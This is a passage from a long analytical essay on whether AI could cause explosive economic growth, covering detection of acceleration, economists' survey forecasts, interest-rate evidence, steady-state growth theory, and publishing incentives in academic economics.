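Small improvements give more warning because there are more of them. The observer judges acceleration from the gaps between improvements, and a trend shows up much sooner in 130 gaps than in nine. The observer also knows the original rate of progress and exactly how fast it would accelerate. If the original rate were unknown, the test might need about 60% more improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this.

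If each improvement doubles software quality, a government that needs a year to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing must start while the average wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. At the model's illustrative starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the government would already be late.

National statistics are less detailed, but they could still give several years' warning if growth in the whole economy accelerated gradually. For a rough calculation, assume that growth starts at 2% and that chance moves it by about 1 percentage point in a typical year. With the same 5% error rate, the results are:

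| How the growth rate changes | Detection after | Growth rate by then | Further time until growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth each year | 8 years | 4.3% | 20 years |
| Doubles every two years | 3 years | 5.7% | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 2 years | 8% | 2 years |

This also assumes that the observer knows which pattern to look for. Recessions and investment booms last several years and could hide an acceleration or look like one, so detecting it in practice would take longer.

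AI research could accelerate long before the rest of the economy does. Software is a small part of GDP, and companies took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026. But in the year to the third quarter, American output per hour grew at close to its average rate since 1947.

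## Forecasts and market prices

National statistics can show an acceleration only after it has begun. Forecasts and market prices might signal one earlier because they depend on what people expect.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

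Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but companies need not have adopted it yet.

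Economists on average gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The chance of rapid progress was 13% according to superforecasters and 18% according to the public. Respondents then forecast average annual GDP growth, both overall and for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts, with employees of AI companies and policy researchers combined as AI experts:

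| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if progress is rapid | Typical 80% range for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The abstract of Karger and colleagues reports a forecast of "around 4%" growth after rapid progress, but that figure combines the expert groups, and economists alone expect less. These economists are still more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Eight of nine other forecasts for 2025–29 are between 1.9% and 2.1%.

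Growth of 3.5% would be fast for a modern rich country, though the American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Even the top of the typical economist's range, 7%, is less than a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Karger and colleagues also asked whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress or about what it would do to the economy. They split the total variance of the growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

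| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Almost all the disagreement among economists is therefore about the economic effects of a given level of AI. By contrast, Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that people disagreed mainly about AI progress and largely agreed on its economic effects.

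The last row is small partly because growth differs so little between scenarios. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, the same change would raise expected growth by more than 3.5 points.

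The calculation also could not show whether anyone expected explosive growth, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. A forecast of 30% would count as 10%. They add that economists may have pictured different kinds of AI within the same scenario. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about AI.

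The result suggests that faster AI progress alone would not change many economists' minds about growth. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. If they raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and kept those forecasts, their overall forecast would rise only from about 2.5% to 2.8%. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

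### Why the forecasts stay near 3%

The most common reason economists gave for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption of AI. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Many also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and less immigration, or shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more because none ever has.

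Respondents whose overall growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of the years from 2025 to 2029 would pass before AI had all those abilities. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the forecasts for 2045–49, when companies would have had fifteen years or more to adopt AI. Electric motors took about 40 years to supply half the power in American factories, and a similar delay for AI could last past 2050. But companies had to rebuild their factories around the motors, whereas AI that does cognitive work can run on computers they already own.

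In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expects labour productivity to grow by 4% a year in 2045–49. By Jones and Tonetti's accounting, machines would have to take over about 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year to produce that growth, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. The rate has been 1.7% a year since 1950, and about 4% in the industries that automated fastest. The median economist thus seems to expect such AI to automate work more slowly than those industries already have.

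This could still be right if the last human tasks are very hard to automate or if regulation protects them. Some of the other reasons are less convincing. Several economists thought GDP could be lower if many people left the workforce, but in models where machines replace labour, people leave because machines do their work, so output need not fall.

The survey may also have encouraged cautious answers. Its web pages displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have stayed too close to it. Respondents could win prizes for well-argued reasons, but their pay did not depend on accuracy. Professional norms may also make economists cautious. About 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel prize winners. The questions skipped 2030 to 2044, so they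 would miss a burst of very fast growth that began and ended in those years.

Other surveys of economists have been less detailed. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey of European economists in which 64% said that AI would raise world growth to 4–6% over the next decade and 36% expected no change. Many of the 64% commented that they expected a smaller increase. In another survey, the median economist expected human-level machine intelligence after 2070 and the median AI researcher expected it before 2050, though the answers depended on the wording. An American panel polled in 2025 mostly agreed that AI would raise productivity but was unsure by how much.

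### How earlier forecasts of AI have done

Nobody can yet score growth forecasts for 2030 or 2050, but forecasts of AI progress have a short track record. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

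The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

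Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts of AI progress for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but forecasters underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. The much larger errors came over the following nine months.

Todd's evidence is about AI's abilities and revenue, not the accuracy of forecasts of national growth. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. That is only about a third of 1% of American GDP. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP by now, and there hasn't been one.

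The record therefore suggests that 14% was too low a probability for rapid progress, but it does not test the forecast that rapid progress would raise growth to only 3.5%. Forecasters can badly underestimate AI progress and still be right about growth if companies adopt AI slowly.

Researchers who follow AI closely also disagree about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether better software could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thought the evidence did not yet support this.

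Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about one half if AI could do most or all human work. Erdil's later median date for full automation is 2040. For 2045–49, at least five years after that date, the economists' median growth forecast is 2.5%, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress. Growth in the 2040s could therefore settle much of this disagreement, but growth before 2030 probably could not.

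### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake, unlike survey respondents. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose looking at long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, because an extra dollar will mean little to them by then, and no reason to save for that date if they expect to be dead. In both cases lenders would demand higher interest.

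A standard formula for this is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of death

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, impatience adds 1% and the risk of death is negligible, the interest rate is 3% when consumption grows by 2% a year and 31% when it grows by 30%. A 5% yearly risk of human extinction would add 5 points. A high rate therefore cannot distinguish good AI from disastrous AI, but a very low one suggests that investors confidently expect neither.

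The effect is much smaller if investors think either outcome is only possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, by the time a bond pays out, its holder will be dead or so rich that the money is worthless to them. The bond is then worth 10% less today. Spread over the years until it pays out, that loss in value raises the interest rate by the following amounts:

| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
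|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If investors gave such an outcome a 10% chance within 30 years, interest rates would move by a third of a percentage point. Ordinary events also move rates by that much, so it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors were considering the outcome at all. It would be easy to tell if they thought it 90% likely.

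The test also requires real interest rates to rise with expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues checked this with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates predicted faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than data points. They found the same relationship when they compared changes in rates with changes in growth forecasts and with unexpected news about patents. They also found it in 89 countries, using surveys of expected inflation to calculate real rates.

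Earlier studies had found only a weak or negative relationship between expected growth and interest rates, but many of them used short-term rates. Over a year or two, high interest rates slow the economy by discouraging borrowing, which hides the effect of expected growth on rates. The new evidence is better suited to the question, but it covers only ordinary growth rates. None of these countries has ever expected 30% growth, so nobody has observed how that would affect interest rates.

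Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, still discusses why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of fast growth.

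Markets could be wrong for a long time. An investor who expects explosive growth can sell long-term bonds and profit if other investors come to agree and rates rise. But if they don't agree until AI has transformed the economy, the profit arrives when an extra dollar is worth least. The bet also loses money whenever rates fall for unrelated reasons. Todd's finding that most forecasters misjudged AI's progress also makes it more plausible that investors have.

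### How bonds react to new AI models

One way to reduce the influence of other events is to measure how interest rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple version of the interest-rate test, good news about AI should raise long-term rates.

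Rates fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and were smaller and statistically insignificant around the other releases.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things moved interest rates in those years. Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with randomly chosen dates and with dates of other economic news, and checked that no three releases accounted for the pattern. The falls often remained statistically significant at longer maturities. These checks make coincidence less likely, but they can't rule out the effect of other news that arrived at the same time.

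If the standard formula is right, the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Both would be odd reactions to news that AI was progressing faster. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy households, who save a large share of their income and buy safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Greater uncertainty can also lead people to save more, but it seems to explain little of the fall.

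In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Households differ in what they own, so an average that includes the owners of AI is a poor guide to what buyers of safe bonds expect. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that expectations of AI could instead push interest rates up well before any breakthrough, as households competed to accumulate wealth. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on who gains from it and who buys the bonds.

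The effect of growth on interest rates may also depend on what people can buy when they are richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that growth can take different forms. If AI gave people only more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter little to them. If it led to new products they badly wanted, such as treatments that added decades to their lives, they might keep saving to afford them.

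These objections weaken the case for reading low interest rates as a forecast of slow growth. Companies' investment also suggests faster expected growth than bond prices do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, which argues that the large technology companies' spending on AI makes sense only if they expect high but very uncertain GDP growth. But these are the expectations of a few companies that hope to sell AI. Bond prices reflect the views of a much broader group of investors, though most of them may have given little thought to growth of 30% a year.

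## Why growth theory assumes a steady rate

The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects American growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even if AI progresses rapidly. Standard growth models also converge to a modest, constant rate. Economists built them to reproduce the steady growth that Kaldor described, and the models do so only under very particular assumptions.

### Uzawa's theorem

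In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa showed that if output per worker grows at a constant rate, while capital and labour each keep a constant share of income, technological progress must have the same effect as an increase in the number of workers. This is why A multiplies L in Solow's equation. *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Jones and Scrimgeour, 2004) gives a modern statement and proof.

Suppose output and capital both grow by 2% a year in an economy with a fixed number of workers. After 35 years, both have doubled. Doubling every input doubles output, so the economy behaves as if the number of workers had doubled too.

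Now suppose progress instead makes every machine 2% more productive each year. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1, the supply of workers increasingly limits output and growth fades. If it is above 1, machines take over more and more of production and growth accelerates. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is exactly 1, and in that case an economist can describe the same progress as improving either machines or workers.

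Jones and Scrimgeour call the theorem "very restrictive". Economists in the 1960s looked for a reason why progress should be purely labour-improving and found no clear answer. Trammell and Korinek give a later explanation, which is that firms can accumulate capital but not workers, so inventors usually profit most from making scarce labour more productive. Irmen (2016), in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*, argues that when models of inventors' choices produce purely labour-improving progress, the result is mainly an artefact of the models' mathematics.

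Even if the explanation is right, it holds only while labour is scarce. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on improving machines once machines can easily replace people. The theorem does not cover an economy in which machines do all the work, because it requires labour's share of income to stay above zero. Jones and Scrimgeour include this condition mainly to exclude "AK" models, in which output is proportional to capital.

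### Equations that must be exactly linear

A quantity grows at a constant percentage rate only if its increase is exactly proportional to its size, as in dx/dt = x. Every model with steady long-run growth therefore needs an equation of this form, as Charles Jones explains in *Growth and Ideas* (2004). The models differ mainly in what x stands for. It is technology in Solow's model, capital in AK models, workers' skills in Robert Lucas's 1988 model, and the stock of ideas in Paul Romer's 1990 model.

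Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

Romer set β at zero, so the exponent on A is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if the exponent differs slightly from 1, assuming that the number of researchers is fixed and technology at first improves by 2% a year.

| Exponent on A | Growth after 150 years | After 500 years | After 900 years |
|---|---|---|---|
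| 0.95 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.05 | 2.4% | 4% | 20% |

At 0.95 growth fades towards zero, and at 1.05 technology becomes infinite after 1,000 years. Yet the growth rates in the three cases are still close together after 150 years, which is about as long as the record of steady American growth. It would therefore be hard to tell from that record which path the economy was on.

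Critics have objected to such exact requirements since the 1960s, and their objection helps explain why several early models of this kind did not catch on. Jones replies that Solow's model has the same weakness, because it simply assumes that technology grows at a constant rate. An economist who wants a model to produce steady growth has to include a linear equation somewhere, and can at least look for evidence that it belongs there.

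### Jones's test

In Romer's equation, if the exponent on A is 1, the growth rate depends on the number of researchers. If λ is also 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, which is easy to check. Romer assumed a fixed workforce, which avoided the problem that a growing population would keep raising the growth rate.

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared this prediction with the data. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. According to Romer's equation, that increase should have raised growth from 2% to about 10%. But total factor productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and fell in France and Japan.

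Growth of income per person had not risen either. Jones fitted a trend line to American data from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The projection was only about 5% above actual income per person.

These data cannot rule out modest changes in growth. Average growth from 1950 to 1987 was within 0.1 percentage points of the average before 1929, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +1.9 points. A rise of eight points would be far outside that range, so the evidence against Romer's equation is strong.

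Jones also tested AK models, in which a permanently higher investment rate makes growth permanently faster. In rich countries after 1950, extra investment raised growth for no more than eight to ten years. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* replies that data going back to the nineteenth century show a strong link between investment and growth. But companies also invest more when they expect fast growth, which weakens the link as evidence for these models.

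Several economists tried to save Romer's approach by assuming that the number of products grows with the population. Researchers then have to spread their work across more products, so a larger population need not mean faster growth. But this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, growth still accelerates. If it rises faster, the model loses the result these economists wanted to preserve, that a larger share of people in research raises long-run growth.

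### Policy becomes a matter of levels

Jones's own solution, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), was to set the exponent below 1, which makes β positive. In this semi-endogenous model, long-run growth equals population growth multiplied by λ/β, so a government cannot permanently change the growth rate by paying for more research.

If a government doubled the share of people who work in research, with λ at 1 and β at 3, technology would eventually be about 26% more advanced than otherwise. That would be a very large gain from a single policy, but growth would then return to its old rate. Jones notes in *Growth and Ideas* that a research subsidy could even lower long-run growth if it led people to do more research and have fewer children.

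If this model is right, nearly all the effects of taxes, subsidies and schools are level effects, which economists already study. Jones thought this result might be needed to fit the data, since nothing in a century of American history seemed to have changed the growth rate permanently. But the result covers only conventional policies, such as subsidies, that leave the model's equations unchanged. It does not cover a technology that lets machines do research, because that would change the equations.

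The model still needs a linear equation, now for population. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, defends this with the example of cell division. One cell becomes two, then four, then eight, and people also reproduce in proportion to their number. This is a better reason for a linear equation than anyone has found for ideas or skills, but it doesn't explain why the birth rate should stay high enough for the population to keep growing.

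Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of the 2% annual growth in the United States since 1950, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. The rest came from more education, a larger share of people in research, and a better match between people and jobs. None of these can increase forever, so the model implies that the United States has been growing several times faster than its long-run rate.

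Jones explains how growth could still look steady. In Solow's model, a single rise in the investment rate speeds up growth only for a while, but a series of rises can keep growth high for decades. Schooling and research may have had a similar effect because they increased smoothly.

Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth stayed steady. This is weaker evidence against Jones than it first appears, because Americans also use ideas from other countries, so the relevant population is that of every country doing research. But the slowdown does mean that something else had to keep research effort growing.

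### Leaving out explosive growth

Some economists rule out explosive growth by assumption. In their 2026 paper on automating AI research, Davidson and colleagues give as examples a model by Ernest Liu and Song Ma and another by Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego. Both models describe networks in which discoveries in one field or industry help researchers in others.

An example with two fields shows how much such an assumption can matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in scientific instruments improves materials by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in materials improves instruments by 0.8%. An initial 1% gain in instruments then leads to a further gain of 0.64%, and the gains keep shrinking, as they do when the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition is below 1. If each effect were 1.1% instead, the further gain would be 1.21%, and the gains would keep growing. Economists who allow only effects below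 1% exclude this second case.

The assumption was reasonable for their questions. Liu and Ma wanted to know how to divide research between fields, and Ngai and Samaniego wanted to explain why productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. Both questions are easier to answer for an economy on a balanced growth path. But because they assumed steady growth, their results are not evidence that explosive growth cannot happen.

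Economists often exclude these cases because no real economy can produce infinite output. That justifies rejecting the date at which the model's output becomes infinite, but not ignoring the years before it. Growth might rise from 2% to 30% in those years without reaching any physical limit.

### Models of a past change in growth

A smaller group of economists does model large changes in the growth rate. In *Unified Growth Theory*, Galor (2025) criticises growth theorists for studying societies as if someone had "parachuted" them into the modern era. His theory covers the whole of human history with one set of equations.

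For most of that history, as in Kremer's theory, population growth used up the gains from better technology but also made new ideas appear faster. Technology eventually improved so quickly that people needed schooling to keep up. Parents began to spend more on each child's education and, later, to have fewer children. Population growth no longer used up the gains, and income per person began to rise steadily.

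Galor compares the shift from stagnation to growth with a kettle, in which water heats for a long time before it boils. In his model, poverty is a stable equilibrium that disappears when technological progress passes a threshold. The shift doesn't require a sudden shock, which fits the evidence that productivity rose only gradually during the Industrial Revolution.

Galor also thinks that people inclined to invest in their children became more common over time. In records of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec, founders with moderately large families had more descendants after several generations than those with the largest families. This supports the idea that investing in fewer children could lead to more descendants in the long run, but the records cover only two centuries in one colony, so they cannot establish how human populations changed over thousands of years.

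In 2002 Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published a simpler model, in which people can produce goods in two ways. The old way needs land, which is in fixed supply, and the new way needs only workers and capital. At first the new way is too unproductive for anyone to use. If it starts out a fifth as productive as the old way and gains on it by 1% a year, nobody adopts it for about 160 years. Then production shifts to the new way, the fixed supply of land no longer limits growth, and the economy behaves as it does in Solow's model. Galor objects that Hansen and Prescott take the changes in technology and population growth as given, so they explain the switch but not what drives it.

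In both models, income per person alone gives little warning of the change. Galor notes that Thomas Malthus declared in 1798 that poverty could not be overcome, just as people were beginning to escape it.

Both models place the change in the past and end with sustained modern growth. They were designed in hindsight to produce the Industrial Revolution, so a good fit does not show that they could have predicted it. The models show how a growth rate can change after a long stable period, but they give no estimate of whether or when it will change again.

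### Is steady growth harder to explain?

Roodman argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. If output can increase every input, including technology and the number of inventors, steady growth essentially never occurs in a standard model. Economists get it only by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate or by setting an exponent to exactly the right value. Roodman quotes Solow's warning that the steady state "may be a dangerous place" for growth theory to end.

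Jones defends the assumption of steady growth in *Growth and Ideas*, arguing that any useful model has to reproduce well over a century of steady American growth. This will probably require an equation that is at least nearly linear. Jones doubts that economists would make much progress by abandoning the assumption.

Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his explanation of acceleration depends on the link between output and the number of inventors. Falling birth rates broke that link, so his simpler theory fits the recent data worse.

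Jones is right that a model should fit the best data, but those data come from a period when people did almost all the research. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which machines do it. An economist can also fit the record without assuming that growth will stay steady. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, decades of nearly steady growth can end in either an explosion or a slowdown.

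## What academic economists are rewarded for studying

Growth is a large subject in economics. *What's Worth Knowing* (Andre and Falk, 2025) reports that growth, innovation and development together account for about 8.5% of the average economist's recent articles. But few of these articles are about what could move growth in the richest countries far from 2% a year.

Nobody seems to have counted the economics papers on growth far outside the historical range. The closest thing to a count is in Noy and Noy (2022), *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, which cited eight papers that took seriously the possibility of AI transforming the economy. These were only examples, so the true number was higher. The eight papers had 12 authors, which is enough to refute an online claim that fewer than a dozen economists take the idea seriously, but is still very few compared with the roughly 54,000 active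 researchers Andre and Falk identified.

Economists may avoid studying growth far outside the historical range because the topic doesn't suit their methods or wouldn't help their careers. They may also think such growth is unlikely, or that they would have nothing useful to say about it.

### The usual scale of the debate

The standard argument for studying growth policy is that small differences in growth rates compound. A recession that lowers output by 4% for two years costs 8% of one year's output. A policy that raised growth from 2% to 2.1% would leave income about 5% higher after fifty years, and the gap would keep widening. Growth economists have therefore argued that finding policies with even small effects on long-run growth would raise living standards more than all past research on smoothing recessions has.

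Even the large changes considered in this debate are small compared with explosive growth. During the American presidential campaign of 2015, economists disagreed over whether the economy could grow by 4% a year for a decade. In an essay for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, John Cochrane argued that it could. His programme included a single tax on consumption, free trade, almost open immigration, and the end of most subsidies and occupational licences. Ten years of 4% growth would leave output about 21% higher than ten years of 2% growth. Explosive growth would raise output almost 14-fold over the same period.

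Many economists had told reporters that 4% growth was unrealistic. Cochrane thought they mostly doubted that any likely president would adopt such a programme, and that they should have said so. Economists who say only whether an outcome will happen, and not whether it could, can make it sound impossible when they merely think it unlikely.

A 1% chance that growth rises from 2% to 30% adds 0.28 percentage points to expected growth, almost three times as much as the policy that raises growth to 2.1%. Economists study policies because governments can choose them, so the argument for studying small effects extends to a small chance of explosive growth only if research could change the odds or help people prepare.

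### Hard methods and soft questions

In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), the economist George Akerlof argues that his profession rewards "hard" research over "soft" and so neglects important problems that are difficult to study in a hard way. Hard research uses formal mathematics, or statistics that can separate cause from coincidence. Soft research relies more on description, interviews, history and judgement.

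Several things could explain this preference. Committees can judge technique more easily than importance, and the field attracts people who enjoy technique. Economists also take pride in being more rigorous than other social scientists. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) cites a survey from the early 2000s in which 77% of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics was the most scientific of the social sciences.

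According to Noy and Noy, this preference means in practice that almost every economics paper has to be one of three kinds. A theory paper describes a general mechanism in mathematics. An empirical paper estimates the effect of one thing on another, such as class size on later earnings. A structural paper builds a model of a particular market or system, fills in numbers from data, and uses it to work out what would happen under a different policy.

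The best evidence for an empirical paper comes from a change that affected some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a rule caps classes at 40 pupils, a year group of 40 can stay in one large class, but a year group of 41 must be split into two small ones. Because the two year groups are otherwise much alike, an economist can compare the pupils years later to estimate the effect of class size. Economists can't make a similar comparison for the growth rate of the world economy, because there is only one world and its growth rate has changed greatly only a few times. Noy and Noy list "the most plausible trajectories for economic growth over the rest of this century" among the questions that these standards exclude.

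They find the same problem in climate economics. One version of William Nordhaus's best-known climate model calculates damage to the world economy as 0.00236 times the square of the rise in temperature in degrees Celsius. This gives a loss of about 2% of output for 3 degrees of warming and 8.5% for 6 degrees. The formula is easy to work with, but it leaves out a sudden collapse of ice sheets or farming. Noy and Noy attribute this omission to the preference for hardness, because nobody can estimate the probability of such events from past data and economists are reluctant to use expert judgement instead. Growth models that assume a steady rate similarly exclude extreme outcomes.

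Noy and Noy wrote for a collection of essays on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They support their argument with examples rather than a systematic comparison of papers, and they note an important exception, which is that theorists can study very long-run growth with methods the profession already respects. Romer's 1990 model, Kremer's theory of population and technology, and Jones's *The End of Economic Growth* all appeared in leading journals. The preference for hard methods can therefore explain the lack of forecasts and scenarios better than it explains a lack of theory.

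AI makes the problem worse for empirical work because it changes so quickly. Andre and Falk cite an estimate that articles in top journals typically take about three years from submission to publication. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 131 days, as it has recently in METR's tests, it grows about 330-fold in three years. A careful experiment on AI may describe tools that nobody uses by the time it is published.

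### Five journals and a tenure decision

Young academics in American universities usually have about seven years to earn tenure, a permanent post. In economics, the decision depends heavily on publishing in five journals: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*.

Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed economists whom the top 35 American departments hired between 1996 and 2010. They compared people who had published the same number of articles in different places:

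| Articles in the five journals | Increase in the rate of receiving tenure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 230% |
| 3 | 310% |

The five journals accepted 15% of submissions in 1980 and 6% in 2012. At the 2012 rate, an author who submitted a paper to all five would have about a 27% chance of at least one acceptance, if the decisions were independent. Nobody has measured how much an unusual subject lowers the odds, but if it halved the acceptance rate to 3%, that chance would fall to 14%, and a cautious economist would choose another subject.

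Heckman and Moktan also find that many influential papers appeared outside the five journals. The most cited of these is Robert Lucas's 1988 paper on growth through workers' skills, published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. Lucas was already one of the best-known economists in the world and did not need another article in the five journals. Departments also give little credit for books, although Gordon's and Galor's are among the broadest work on growth.

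Heckman and Moktan say they do not prove that these rewards change what young economists study. They measure the rewards and assume that economists respond to them as other people would. The rewards are also the same for every subject, so they can explain why economists neglect large changes in growth only if papers on such changes are harder to publish in the five journals.

A little evidence suggests that papers on transformative AI are hard to publish. All those that Noy and Noy cited in 2022 were working papers or book chapters, although several had very prominent authors. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec 2024), which discusses long-run growth, appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, a journal far outside the top five. Editors rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* seven times without sending it to referees. When one journal finally sent it out,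 the referees objected that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. *Economic Modelling* later accepted it.

One would expect those objections if the preference for hard methods were the obstacle. But most economics papers are rejected at least once, and a few cases can't show whether these papers fared worse than other theoretical papers of similar quality. Some of the editors just thought the subject was outside their journal's scope.

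### What economists say they want

Many economists dislike the present system. In 2020 Andre and Falk surveyed almost 8,000 economists from around the world, and 56% of those asked wanted more research on important questions even at the cost of weaker evidence about cause and effect. Only 26% wanted the opposite. In a second survey, in 2022, they asked about 1,100 economists to guess what their colleagues had answered:

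| Change in economic research | Wanted it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| More important questions, less certainty about causes | 56% | 32% |
| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 41% |
| More disruptive research | 67% | 37% |

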